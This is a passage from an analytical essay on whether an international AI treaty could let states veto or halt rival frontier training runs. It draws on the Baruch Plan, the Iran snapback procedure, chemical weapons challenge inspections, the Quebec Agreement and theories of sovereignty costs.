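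His fear that the plan would leave the Soviet Union permanently behind was more reasonable. The Soviets would have had to give up their own work on a bomb and then rely on a majority friendly to Washington to decide when the United States would give up its bombs. Even after that, American scientists would still have known how to build one.

The Soviet Union opposed a second report in September 1947, and by May 1948 the commission had admitted it was deadlocked. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have approved all the commission's reports, including the plan to limit the veto. The General Assembly approved the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its resolution was not binding. In November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, the Assembly agreed to suspend the commission's work.

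Soviet documents cast doubt on whether any voting rule would have saved the plan. Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November 1946, after the Americans had attacked the Soviet position for not addressing control, he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council's framework. The Wilson Center cautions that his approval does not mean he wanted an agreement or thought one was possible. Some forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The veto was a serious obstacle in the talks, but a government determined to build the bomb could also have used it as an excuse not to agree.

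### Why the Americans could offer to give up the veto

In 1945 the American government would not join an organization that could act against its will, but a year later it proposed giving one that power over atomic energy. Wu attributes the change to the bomb's destructive power and to growing distrust of the Soviet Union. American officials expected violations to come from Moscow or its allies, and they had already seen Soviet diplomats use the veto often.

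The friendly majority must have made the offer easier, but that majority did not last. The United States cast no vetoes in the Council's first 24 years because it could win without them. After decolonization brought in many new members, it began to lose votes, and it cast its first veto in 1970. From then until 1991, it cast more than half of the Council's vetoes. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have faced these less friendly majorities without a veto over atomic sanctions.

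The American government might sign an AI treaty that let a majority of states order a halt if its allies held most of the votes, and China would refuse for the same reason. But the members and their loyalties could change while the treaty was in force, so the American government would also have to consider how a future majority might vote.

### Whether an AI treaty should copy the rule

The best reason to copy the Security Council's rule is that the United States and China might then join. Each could veto an order to shut down its leading laboratory, so neither would have to trust a majority of other states. They would also gain a permanent forum for complaints, and any halt they agreed on could bind every member. In 1945 the great powers made the veto a condition of taking part, and there is little reason to think that the two leading AI powers would ask for less.

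The rule also keeps a treaty from requiring enforcement that nobody could safely carry out. Suppose the Council could order the Texas run to stop over an American objection. If Washington refused, the other members would have to back down, impose economic penalties on the world's largest economy or attack a nuclear-armed state. Baruch accepted that war might be the final penalty. Two of the three American military chiefs whose views Wu reports, Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz, doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable. Chips that need foreign signatures might allow a halt without an attack, but they would make losing the vote even more dangerous for a state.

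A copy of the P5 rule would do nothing to stop the programs that matter most. American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, and neither government could halt the other's work. If China feared that the Texas model would break into its power grid, signing the treaty would give it no protection. The United States would gain no protection from a dangerous Chinese model either. Both could therefore accept the rule easily, but their acceptance would be almost no evidence of whether they would accept a foreign veto.

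The treaty could still have some value by binding everyone else. If a company moved its training to a third country to escape national rules, the Council could order that country to stop it. If the United States and China both feared a reckless newcomer, neither would have a reason to block the order. They might also welcome a rule that kept others from catching up, but such a rule would make other countries less willing to sign.

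In practice, the veto also protects the allies of the permanent members. By the end of October 2026 the United States had cast 95 vetoes, 51 of them to protect Israel, and Russia had used 18 of its vetoes to protect Syria. If an American company trained its model in an allied country, the United States could veto a halt there as well. China could do the same for a partner that hosted Chinese developers. The Council could then stop only programs that no permanent member protected, and these are unlikely to include many of the most advanced ones.

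Copying the P5 exactly would also exempt Britain, France and Russia, whatever the size of their AI programs. Drafters could limit the veto to the United States and China, but the other three would then have to accept a weaker position than they hold in the Security Council. Countries outside the P5 would have less reason to accept the veto than they had in San Francisco, because they would be limiting their own programs while the American and Chinese programs, the two largest sources of danger, remained free to continue.

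A compromise might let a majority order inspections but keep the veto over penalties. Gromyko suggested something close to this in February 1947, when he insisted on the veto for sanctions but accepted that the control body could carry out inspections under its own rules and decide some matters by majority vote. Soviet statements on the form of control stayed vague, so it is hard to tell how much inspection Moscow would have allowed. In the case of the Texas run, inspectors could examine the model over American objections and publish what they found, but Washington could still veto a halt. China would at least learn more about the danger, and the United States would have to defend its refusal to governments that had seen the evidence. Even under this arrangement, the American and Chinese governments would both have secrets to protect from the inspectors.

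## Stops that a single state can trigger: snapback sanctions and challenge inspections

In the Security Council, a state that wants action needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The great powers have also accepted arrangements under which action goes ahead unless its opponents win a vote. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, one government's complaint could bring back UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one government can send international inspectors into another country unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote against it. The United States and China agreed to both rules for good reasons, but few of those reasons would apply to a halt of their own AI programs.

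### How one complaint could restore sanctions

In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231 endorsing the deal that July, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The resolution provided for ending the Council's earlier sanctions on Iran and included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring them.

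Any state in the deal could start the procedure by notifying the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" of the commitments. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If the Council did not adopt the draft, the old sanctions applied again after the 30 days, even if no other state agreed with the complaint.

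The Council therefore voted on whether to continue the relief, not on whether to impose sanctions. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) notes that the procedure was deliberately designed to get around the veto, but it also let a permanent member use its veto to bring the sanctions back. If Britain had complained and the other fourteen members had all thought the complaint groundless and voted to continue the relief, Britain could have vetoed their resolution and the sanctions would have returned.

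Any state in the deal could start the 30 days by complaining, but only the permanent members could be sure of bringing the sanctions back, because they could veto continued relief. Germany had no veto, so it needed a permanent member to use one, or enough members to withhold their votes that the draft resolution fell short of nine.

### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. In August 2020, his administration asked the UN Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was due to expire that October. Only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted for the resolution. Russia and China voted against it, and the other eleven members abstained. On 20 August, the administration tried to trigger snapback instead.

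American lawyers argued that Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant and contained nothing that took this status away. In their view, Trump had left a political arrangement, and leaving it could not change the rights that a Council resolution had created. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members, including Britain and France, rejected the notice on the grounds that a country that had left the deal could no longer use its enforcement procedure.

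Indonesia and then Niger held the Council's presidency during the 30 days, and neither put a draft to a vote. When the period ended, the United States announced that the sanctions were back in force. Almost every other government ignored the announcement, and the Biden administration withdrew the American notice in February 2021.

The American reading was at least arguable, since the resolution did not say whether a participant that withdrew kept its status. But the procedure was automatic only if other governments agreed that the state starting it had the right to do so. The United States could not make them agree, even with a veto and the world's largest economy.

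### The European complaint of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, shortly before Resolution 2231 and the right to use snapback were due to expire on 18 October. France told the Council that Iran had exceeded all the deal's limits. The three governments had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September, but the Europeans did not think Iran had done enough.

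Mishra (2025) reported in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the draft to continue the relief. On 19 September only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it, while nine members voted against and two abstained. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Britain's representative said in the debate that a participant's notification was enough to start the procedure.

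A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months, to April 2026, and lost by the same 4 votes to 9, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

The draft resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief fell five votes short, so the relief would have ended even without a veto. The outcome still depended on holding a vote about continuing the relief rather than about imposing sanctions. Nine members opposed the relief, exactly the number needed to pass a resolution imposing sanctions, but Russia or China could have vetoed that resolution, and Iran would then have kept its relief.

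Russia and China refused to accept the result. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," the Russian representative said after the second vote. Iran called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void". Russia argued that the three European countries had lost the right to enforce the deal by violating it themselves. China mostly blamed the American withdrawal. Britain and France had made a similar objection to the United States in 2020, although the Europeans, unlike the Americans, had never left the deal.

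The dispute has continued for more than a year. In March 2026 the United States complained that Russia and China were still blocking the committee that oversees the sanctions, including the appointment of its chair. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, the two countries also objected to holding the Security Council meeting, but lost the vote 11 to 2. Pakistan's representative said the dispute was also delaying the appointment of chairs for the Council's other committees.

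Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that in September Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions. Eleven members had voted for it. Resolution 2231 had kept the veto from blocking the return of the sanctions, but the panel overseeing them could still be vetoed. An AI treaty could have the same weakness if one state could trigger a halt but the council then had to agree on who would inspect the data centre.

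It is also unclear how much the sanctions have changed Iran's behaviour. In October 2026 the IAEA's head told the Council that Iran had still not given inspectors the access they needed to verify its 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Military attacks on Iran had begun in June 2025, before the sanctions returned, so we cannot attribute the lost access to snapback alone. Sanctions are also weaker than a halt order, because they only pressure a government to stop an activity rather than requiring it to.

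### Why Russia and China could agree to it in 2015

The main reason is that the sanctions could only fall on Iran. Even if Iran had used the procedure to complain about American conduct, the result would have been sanctions on Iran. No complaint could have stopped a Russian, Chinese or American nuclear program.

The downside for Moscow and Beijing was also small and fairly predictable. Snapback could only restore measures that both had voted for between 2006 and 2010, so nobody could use it to impose harsher ones. The resolution protected contracts that companies had signed with Iran before the sanctions returned, as long as the business complied with the deal. The procedure would expire after ten years if nobody used it. In exchange, Russia and China got an agreement they wanted, which Western governments would have been much less willing to sign without a quick way to restore sanctions.

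The expiry date made the procedure easier to accept, but it also encouraged the Europeans to use it. By August 2025 they had to act within weeks or lose the right, and they had to weigh Iran's late concessions against that deadline. A ten-year limit on an AI halt trigger might similarly reassure a government, but give its rival a reason to stop a training run in the tenth year.

China's later conduct is evidence that it would not accept a foreign veto. It voted for the snapback procedure in 2015 but rejected the outcome in 2025, when the penalty fell on Iran, its partner. It would probably resist harder if the target were a Chinese laboratory. But China lost little by refusing over Iran, and it might have been more careful if the United States could have responded by refusing to honour a Chinese complaint.

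### Inspectors at one state's request

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, does apply to the great powers themselves, since the United States, China and Russia are all parties. In Article I, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, each party promises never to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons. A party that suspects another of breaking this promise can request a challenge inspection, which India's national authority for the convention describes in NACWC's *Information About the Convention*. The request can cover any place in the other state's territory, including a military base or a private factory.

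Under Article IX, the request goes to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who must warn the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border. The OPCW's Executive Council can call off the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three-quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

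The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If China asked to inspect a plant in Texas while both countries sat on the council, only the other 39 members could vote. The United States would have to persuade 31 of them within 12 hours. Any nine could let the inspection go ahead by voting for it, abstaining or failing to get instructions from their capitals in time.

The accused state has more influence over what the inspectors see. They may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before they enter the area they asked to inspect. Meanwhile, the two sides can negotiate the area's boundary, and the inspectors watch the exits in case someone drives evidence away. Inside, under rules called managed access, the host may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to a search for banned substances. A host that withholds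 something must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

Managed access came late in the negotiations. In 1984 the Reagan administration proposed inspections that no government could refuse, and critics suspected it of expecting the Soviet Union to reject the idea. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the principle, and American officials then had to think seriously about foreign inspectors in their own military and industrial sites. In 1991 the United States joined Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing rules that gave the host more control. The United States might have made a similar change if Moscow had accepted the Baruch Plan, because a government risks little by offering to give up protection when it expects the other side to refuse.

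No party is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect, although some have accused others of violating it. In 2018 Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury and asked the OPCW to analyse samples, but did not request an inspection of a Russian site. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. It must also consider that inspectors might find nothing because the evidence has gone, which would let the accused claim innocence. Governments have not abused the right, but none has had to admit inspectors against its will either, so there is no way to know whether the United States or China would.

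### The American exception

Congress made some preparations for that case in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which turned the treaty into American law. The Act allows the President to deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The President makes this judgment and needs to find only that a threat is possible.

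The convention has no such exception, and it forbids reservations to its articles. A President who refused an inspection would therefore violate the treaty while complying with domestic law. If the owner of a private site refused entry, the government would also need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, and a judge might decide that a foreign government's suspicion is not enough.

The United States accepted inspections that other states could start alone, but then gave its President a legal way to refuse them. A similar clause in an AI law would largely defeat the purpose of a halt trigger. The most capable American models are almost by definition important to national security, and a President could cite that to refuse nearly any order to stop training one.

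### A vote to begin instead of a vote to stop

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, sets the opposite default. Any party could request an inspection of a suspected nuclear test, but inspectors could go only if at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council voted for it. The council would have 96 hours from the request to decide.

Twenty-two members could stop a test-ban inspection by voting no or abstaining. Under the chemical weapons rule, 22 votes against an inspection would be nine too few to stop it. During the test-ban negotiations, China wanted inspections to require a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, and the United States wanted them to be easier to start. They settled on 30 near the end of the talks.

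After a progress report, due within 25 days, the inspection would continue unless a majority of the council voted to end it. Requiring the council's approval at the start would protect the accused state against a weak suspicion, but once the council had approved an inspection, the state's friends could not end it simply by abstaining.

No one has used this procedure, because the treaty has never entered into force. The United States and China signed it in 1996, but the US Senate voted it down in 1999. Neither country has ratified it, even though it requires a vote before foreigners can search for a nuclear test, as both governments had insisted. Disputes over inspection were only one reason they stayed out, but the history is discouraging for an AI treaty under which a single state could act before any vote.

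### What a snapback-style AI halt might look like

The great powers have let a single state trigger sanctions against a third country, Iran, and send inspectors into their own territory to look for chemical weapons, though a suspected plant could keep running during the visit. A snapback-style AI halt would go further because it would stop work in their own programs. Every party to the chemical weapons treaty has also already promised not to have the weapons, whereas a large training run may be legal until another government objects.

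Suppose an AI treaty set up a council of fifteen states, including the United States and China, and let either of those two give notice against a particular run. The drafters would have to define in advance which runs a notice could cover and what the company had to switch off. Resolution 2231 didn't need such definitions because the sanctions it could restore were already written.

A literal copy of snapback would be too slow. If China gave notice on day 40 of the 120-day run in Texas, the run would continue for 30 days while the council considered the matter, then stop on day 70. A notice given after day 90 would not affect the training, because the run would finish before the 30 days were up. The delay mattered less with Iran, where the sanctions were meant to work over months and years. A training run would have to be stopped before the council voted.

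In that version, the company would save a copy of the unfinished model and stop the run on day 40. Inspectors would test the copy and report by day 60, and the council would vote by day 70 on whether the run could resume. If the council approved, the run would finish on day 150, so an unfounded complaint would delay the run by 30 days. If the vote failed, the stop would continue indefinitely.

The voting rule would determine how much power China got from its notice. If both countries kept a veto, China could veto the run's resumption and stop it for good, whatever the inspectors found. The United States could give notice against a Chinese run on day 41 and veto its resumption in turn. Both programs would then be stopped, and neither could restart unless the two governments reached a deal. Someone who thinks frontier training is too dangerous to continue might welcome this result, but a dispute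 over tariffs or Taiwan could also produce it.

Without vetoes, the accuser would need some allies. If the council followed the chemical weapons rule, lifting the stop would take three-quarters of all fifteen members, or 12 votes, and neither party to the dispute could vote. That leaves 13 voters, so China could keep the American run stopped with the support of any two. If a simple majority of eight could lift the stop, China would need six. The same numbers would apply to an American complaint against a Chinese run, but one of the two countries would find it easier to get the votes. Each would count its likely supporters on the council before agreeing to a rule, as the Soviet Union probably did in 1946.

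Even with a well-chosen threshold, states could dispute whether a notice was valid. Washington could answer China's notice as Moscow answered the European one, by claiming that the accuser had broken the agreement first and so had lost its right to complain. The training run could continue during the dispute unless the chips themselves enforced the halt.

The drafters could close this gap by making every notice take effect at once, whatever the accused state said about the accuser's own conduct, and leaving those accusations for other bodies to deal with later. But then a government secretly training a forbidden model could stop its rival's run and gain up to 30 days on that rival before the council voted.

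## What a government gives up when others can stop its program

A foreign veto over AI would take more control from the United States and China than snapback or challenge inspections do. Political scientists use the term "sovereignty cost" for what a state loses when an outside party can decide a matter that the state used to decide alone.

### Losing the last word, and what comes with it

If China has the power to halt a training run in Texas, it can do so even if American officials are right that its fear is groundless. *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (Hathaway 2008) describes sovereignty as four properties: a state has authority to govern, no authority stands above it, it owes no obedience to outsiders, and it rules a defined territory. Under a foreign veto, Washington would still write and enforce the rules for AI companies in Texas, but someone outside the country could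 overrule it on whether a particular run may continue.

Some Americans would reject a foreign veto on principle. *The Interdependence of National Security and National Sovereignty*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that the United States cannot keep its sovereignty if it cedes any authority over national security decisions to another nation or an international body. On this view, a veto that could stop a training run for ten days would be wrong for the same reason as one that could stop it permanently. American governments have not followed this principle consistently. They accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although Congress gave the President a way to refuse them.

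A government would also have to sign before it knew how others would use their power. Suppose a treaty lets a council halt training runs above a certain size. Three years later, the council decides that twenty linked smaller runs count as one large run, and the rule now covers an American military model that officials thought was exempt. If a rival held the power to halt training instead of a council, the government couldn't know how that rival's future leaders would use it. China would be giving this power to American presidents not yet elected, and it has seen one president leave the Iran nuclear deal three years after his predecessor's government negotiated it.

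Both sides might have to reveal secrets in a dispute. To prove that the Texas model could break into China's power grid, China might have to describe the grid's weaknesses and explain how it knew what an unfinished American model could do. The United States could answer by letting inspectors test the model, but the tests would show them how good American cyber tools had become. A government might drop a sound complaint, or accept an unsound one, to keep its secrets.

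Chip-based vetoes require some disclosure before any dispute begins. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting security cameras and on-site staff representing each major bloc in the plants that make the chips' guarantee processors. They also worry that if one bloc built the guarantee processors for another bloc's chips, it could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict those chips. Two processors, one from each bloc, could check each other's output, which might raise the cost of the security hardware from about 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10. The increase is modest, but both blocs would still have to trust the case around the processors.

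The financial cost is easier to estimate. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a gigawatt data centre, which uses about the output of a large nuclear reactor, as roughly the scale of a current frontier run. If each Nvidia H100 chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, such a site could run about 700,000 of them. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, $500,000 for sixteen, the chips would cost about $22 billion. Spread over five years of use, that is roughly $720 million for a 60-day stop. This rough figure leaves out buildings, staff and lost sales, and newer chips have different prices. If the stop covered only training, the company could recover much of the $720 million by using the idle chips to serve customers.

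Lost time could matter more to the government than the money. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so a 60-day stop of the American program alone would use up more than a quarter of it. If only training stopped, the armed forces would still have their existing models, but a stop on deployment could keep a finished model from them, and a lock on all the chips could disable systems already in use.

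Drafters often can't reduce one of these losses without increasing another. Stricter standards of evidence would prevent some mistaken stops, but both governments would have to disclose more. Letting a council decide when to stop a program would make that power harder for one rival to abuse, but the government would have to predict how a whole organisation would behave.

### Why states seldom delegate decisions about security

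*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, a 2000 article by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal on why governments choose strict or loose forms of international law, gives the standard account of these costs. According to a summary on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, it compares agreements on three dimensions: how binding the obligation is, how precise the rules are, and how much authority the agreement gives others to interpret and apply them. "Hard" law is high on all three, and "soft" law is weaker on at least one. A halt trigger run by a council with fixed compute limits would be very hard law. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 is soft on all three.

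Hathaway quotes a description of sovereignty costs as ranging from different outcomes on particular issues, to lost authority over a whole subject, to "more fundamental encroachments on state sovereignty". For the United States, a training run in Texas that finished two months late would be at the low end. A council that decided which American runs could start would rank higher, and a rule that advanced chips in the country could work only with foreign signatures would be near the top.

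Abbott and Snidal expect a government's losses to be greater in national security than in technical matters, according to Knowt's *Abbot & Snidle*, a set of student notes on their article. A bad ruling on telephone standards costs some companies money, and governments can renegotiate it later. A bad ruling on a weapon could leave a country unable to defend itself and with no later chance to correct the mistake. Delegation adds to the risk, because a body with real authority can make decisions that its founders didn't foresee. A state therefore loses most when it hands over authority on security, as it would with a foreign veto.

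States sometimes accept hard law anyway, mainly because it makes their promises more credible. If breaking a rule damages a government's reputation and an outside body decides what the rule means, the government can't easily explain away a violation. An agreed procedure also spares the parties from negotiating every dispute from scratch. And a body with delegated authority can settle cases the drafters didn't foresee, so the treaty doesn't have to cover everything in advance.

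That last gain would be especially useful for AI, because nobody in 2026 can list every dangerous thing a model might do in 2030. But the same uncertainty makes delegation more frightening, since governments know so little about what the body would have to decide. Abbott and Snidal think states often respond to uncertainty with softer agreements, which let them learn and change course. They also note that states can back a promise with bonding or escrow, putting up something valuable that they lose if they cheat. These arrangements are usually more expensive than law. Chips that stop working without a rival's signature resemble a very large escrow, and they would make the promise to stop more credible than a treaty alone could.

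This theory would predict the soft agreements of 2026, but they are weak evidence for it because two governments that simply didn't want limits on their programs would have made the same agreements.

Hathaway thinks Abbott and Snidal define loss of sovereignty too broadly, because their definition, taken literally, covers any treaty that changes a state's behaviour. She prefers to count only reductions in a state's autonomy, so a state would lose little or no sovereignty under a treaty that gives no outside body any authority. By her measure, the United States and China could promise each other to stop at a certain compute limit and lose almost no sovereignty, as long as each judged its own compliance. Accepting a foreign veto would be a large loss of sovereignty by either definition.

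### The British veto over the American atomic bomb

The United States once gave Britain a veto over the use of its most powerful weapon. British scientists had concluded by 1941 that a uranium bomb was practical, and they shared their findings with the Americans. The American project then grew much larger than Britain's Tube Alloys project, and by early 1943 the Americans had stopped sharing most of their work. Churchill pressed Roosevelt to restore the exchange. In July 1943 he proposed terms to American officials in London, including a promise by each country not to use the bomb without the other's agreement. He and Roosevelt signed the agreement in Quebec on 19 August.

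In the *Quebec Agreement*, reprinted by Atomic Archive, the United States and Britain reasoned that they could finish the bomb sooner by pooling their "brains and resources", and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be wasteful in wartime. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against third parties or sharing information with them. Because the United States was paying most of the cost, Britain let the President decide Britain's share of any postwar commercial benefits. A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members would oversee the work.

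The promise about third parties was a consent requirement, so Britain could have forbidden an attack by staying silent. But it covered only the use of the bomb. Britain could not have stopped the reactors that made the plutonium or the test in New Mexico, so the clause was more like a veto over deploying a finished AI model than a veto over training one. It also depended on American good faith, because American forces held the bombs.

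Britain consented to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan without much debate. Hymans (2009) writes in *Britain and Hiroshima* that on 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, the British military representative on the Combined Policy Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need to know British views on using the bomb. Churchill and John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, then had some minor discussion. The committee met at the Pentagon on 4 July, chaired by Secretary of War Henry Stimson. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record that Wilson told the others Britain agreed to the bomb's use against Japan. According to another extract published by the State Department, Wilson said Churchill might still want to discuss it with President Truman in Berlin.

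Britain took about nine weeks to agree to the use of the atomic bomb, and did so twelve days before the first test. The delay did no harm because the bomb wasn't ready, but an AI training run that needed a new approval every 30 days would have stopped well before the answer came. Britain never refused consent, so we do not know whether the United States would have respected a refusal.

Congress knew nothing about the agreement when it passed a 1946 atomic energy law that largely ended the sharing of information with other countries, including Britain. In May 1947 Dean Acheson of the State Department told the congressional committee on atomic energy about the clause. Its chairman, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, and Arthur Vandenberg, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, were appalled that a foreign government could forbid the United States to use its main weapon. Hickenlooper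 told Secretary of State George Marshall that he would oppose further aid to Britain until the administration had dealt with the clause and a dispute over uranium supplies.

Britain badly needed that aid. On 7 January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with an arrangement called the modus vivendi, which dropped the consent requirement. Britain regained control over its commercial atomic plans, and the United States agreed to share information on some technical subjects. In return, the United States got the Belgian Congo's uranium for the next two years.

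In December 1950, the British tried to recover part of what they had lost, after Truman told reporters that the use of the bomb in Korea was under consideration. Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington, and Truman privately assured him that he would not use the bomb without consulting Britain. Truman's advisers kept that promise out of the published statement, which expressed only Truman's desire to keep Attlee informed.

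Secrecy clearly helped Roosevelt accept the clause. Hathaway points out that a President can make some international agreements without Congress, and Roosevelt made this one without even telling Congress. Once the senators knew about it, the clause lasted less than eight months. Governments could hardly hide an AI treaty, because companies would have to obey it and inspectors would have to visit their sites.

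Roosevelt seemed to give up little by making the promise, because the two allies were both at war with Japan and he could expect Britain to consent whenever he wanted to use the bomb. Britain was still one of America's closest friends in 1947, but the senators objected to the clause anyway, and it did not survive. They would presumably have objected more strongly to a Chinese veto.

It is harder to judge how much wartime need mattered. The preamble suggests that the two countries needed each other, and British scientists did contribute to the bomb. But in early 1943 the Americans running the project had been willing to continue without them, so Roosevelt may have cared as much about keeping Churchill's goodwill as about speed. By the time the senators objected, the war was over and the secret was out, and we can't separate their effects. An AI treaty would have neither wartime need nor secrecy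 in its favor, unless the two governments came to see AI itself as a common enemy.

### Whether a state loses sovereignty by agreeing to a limit

Defenders of strict treaties reply that a government exercises its sovereignty when it chooses to accept a limit. The classic authority is a 1923 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the World Court. In March 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions to Poland through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of every country at peace with it. Germany argued that the treaty could not take away its right to act as a neutral in the conflict between Poland and Soviet Russia.

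The court ruled against Germany by nine votes to three. It refused to treat a promise in a treaty as an abandonment of sovereignty, and held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". So if the United States gave China a halt trigger by treaty, a Chinese halt would not violate American sovereignty in the legal sense, because Washington would have authorised it in advance.

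The court's argument was an awkward fit for Germany, which had signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing a war. Hathaway lists unequal power among the things that can make consent less meaningful. The argument fits the United States and China better, since neither is likely to sign an AI treaty under that kind of pressure. Still, the court was deciding whether Germany's promise was valid, not how much Germany gave up by making it. A government can validly agree to a treaty and still lose something by it, just as a homeowner has the right to sign a mortgage but can then lose the house to the bank.

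Hathaway has a stronger version of the argument, based on a state's right to leave. She writes that states can withdraw from nearly all the bodies to which they delegate authority, so those bodies control them only as long as they agree. Her example is the World Trade Organization (WTO). A withdrawal from the WTO takes effect after six months, which is longer than the 120-day run in Texas, but a member can also ignore a ruling and accept the trade penalties. If a foreign veto works through the chips, the United States could announce its withdrawal on day 40 and the run would still stop. The right to leave therefore protects a government much less when the outside decision takes effect quickly and the government cannot physically disobey it.

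A different counter-argument is that a state without a treaty is less independent than it seems. China today makes the final decisions about its own program but has no say over the Texas run. That freedom is of little use to its people if the American model breaks into its power grid and they lose electricity. The United States would be in the same position with a dangerous Chinese model. Brookings (2017), a book chapter on the American debate over joining the League of Nations, distinguishes a country's sovereign authority (its constitutional independence) from its autonomy (its freedom of action) and its influence over its own fate. A country with a foreign veto over its program would lose autonomy, and probably some authority, but gain influence over a danger that begins abroad.

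Hathaway agrees that delegation can let states achieve goals they could not achieve alone, and so can strengthen their authority in the longer term. This seems right, and it is the best answer to the Heritage Foundation's position. A government that refuses to cede any authority over its security may end up less secure, because other governments will make the decisions that endanger it.

Exchanging vetoes might still be a bad deal for a particular country. If American models are well ahead, the United States would be giving up control over the more valuable program to gain a say over the less valuable one. That could still be worthwhile if the Chinese model were less capable but had worse safeguards. Washington might also think it could protect itself through better network defences or export controls, without letting Beijing stop an American training run. Danger from abroad is a reason to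 want some limit on a rival's program, but a government would have to compare a foreign veto with these alternatives before accepting one.

### How much sovereignty would weigh against the danger

Finke tried to rank what governments would want from the conditions for relaxing an agreement's limits on AI training. He put accuracy first, meaning that the conditions should track whether the danger has fallen. Preserving sovereignty came second. Verifiability, or how clearly everyone can tell that a condition has been met, came third, and precedent in earlier treaties came last.

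He reached this order by reasoning about what governments want, without surveying officials or measuring their choices. His treaty also has no foreign veto that chips could enforce. By preserving sovereignty, he mostly means leaving governments a plausible way out if their view of the risk changes. He warns that a government with too little freedom under an agreement is more likely to violate it. He also warns that states might be less willing to join if a council of experts decided when to relax the limits, because they might disagree with the council about the danger. Governments would presumably resist a rival's power to halt their programs more than they would resist an expert council.

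Finke also assumes that governments care less about sovereignty as their fear of AI grows. His evidence comes from the history of nuclear weapons. He quotes President Kennedy's 1961 warning to the United Nations that war could put an end to mankind, and notes a report that Kennedy estimated the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at one in three or more. Finke thinks such fears led states to accept International Atomic Energy Agency inspections that they would otherwise have found too intrusive.

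Nuclear inspections are weaker evidence that great powers would accept foreign limits on their programs than that other countries would. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and later China decided for themselves which of their civilian sites to open. Their fear of nuclear war may have made them more eager to limit other countries' sovereignty than their own.

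Finke also assumes that the governments in his scenario fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He considers this reasonable because leading AI figures in the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the two risks, and because governments willing to negotiate limits would probably share that fear. But scientists and company executives do not speak for their governments, and the two countries had not agreed to any limits by the end of November 2026. Even under this assumption, Finke ranks sovereignty second.

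Greater fear could also make a government less willing to accept a foreign veto. A government that is frightened by a rival's model because it can break into a power grid would find the same ability valuable in its own model. Evidence of that ability therefore makes a halt seem urgent, but it also shows a government how much it would lose if it were the one that had to stop. The atomic bomb had both effects. It helped bring about the American offer of 1946 to give up a veto, and it made Stalin hurry to build a bomb of his own.

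## The fear that a rival would use the halt to freeze a lead

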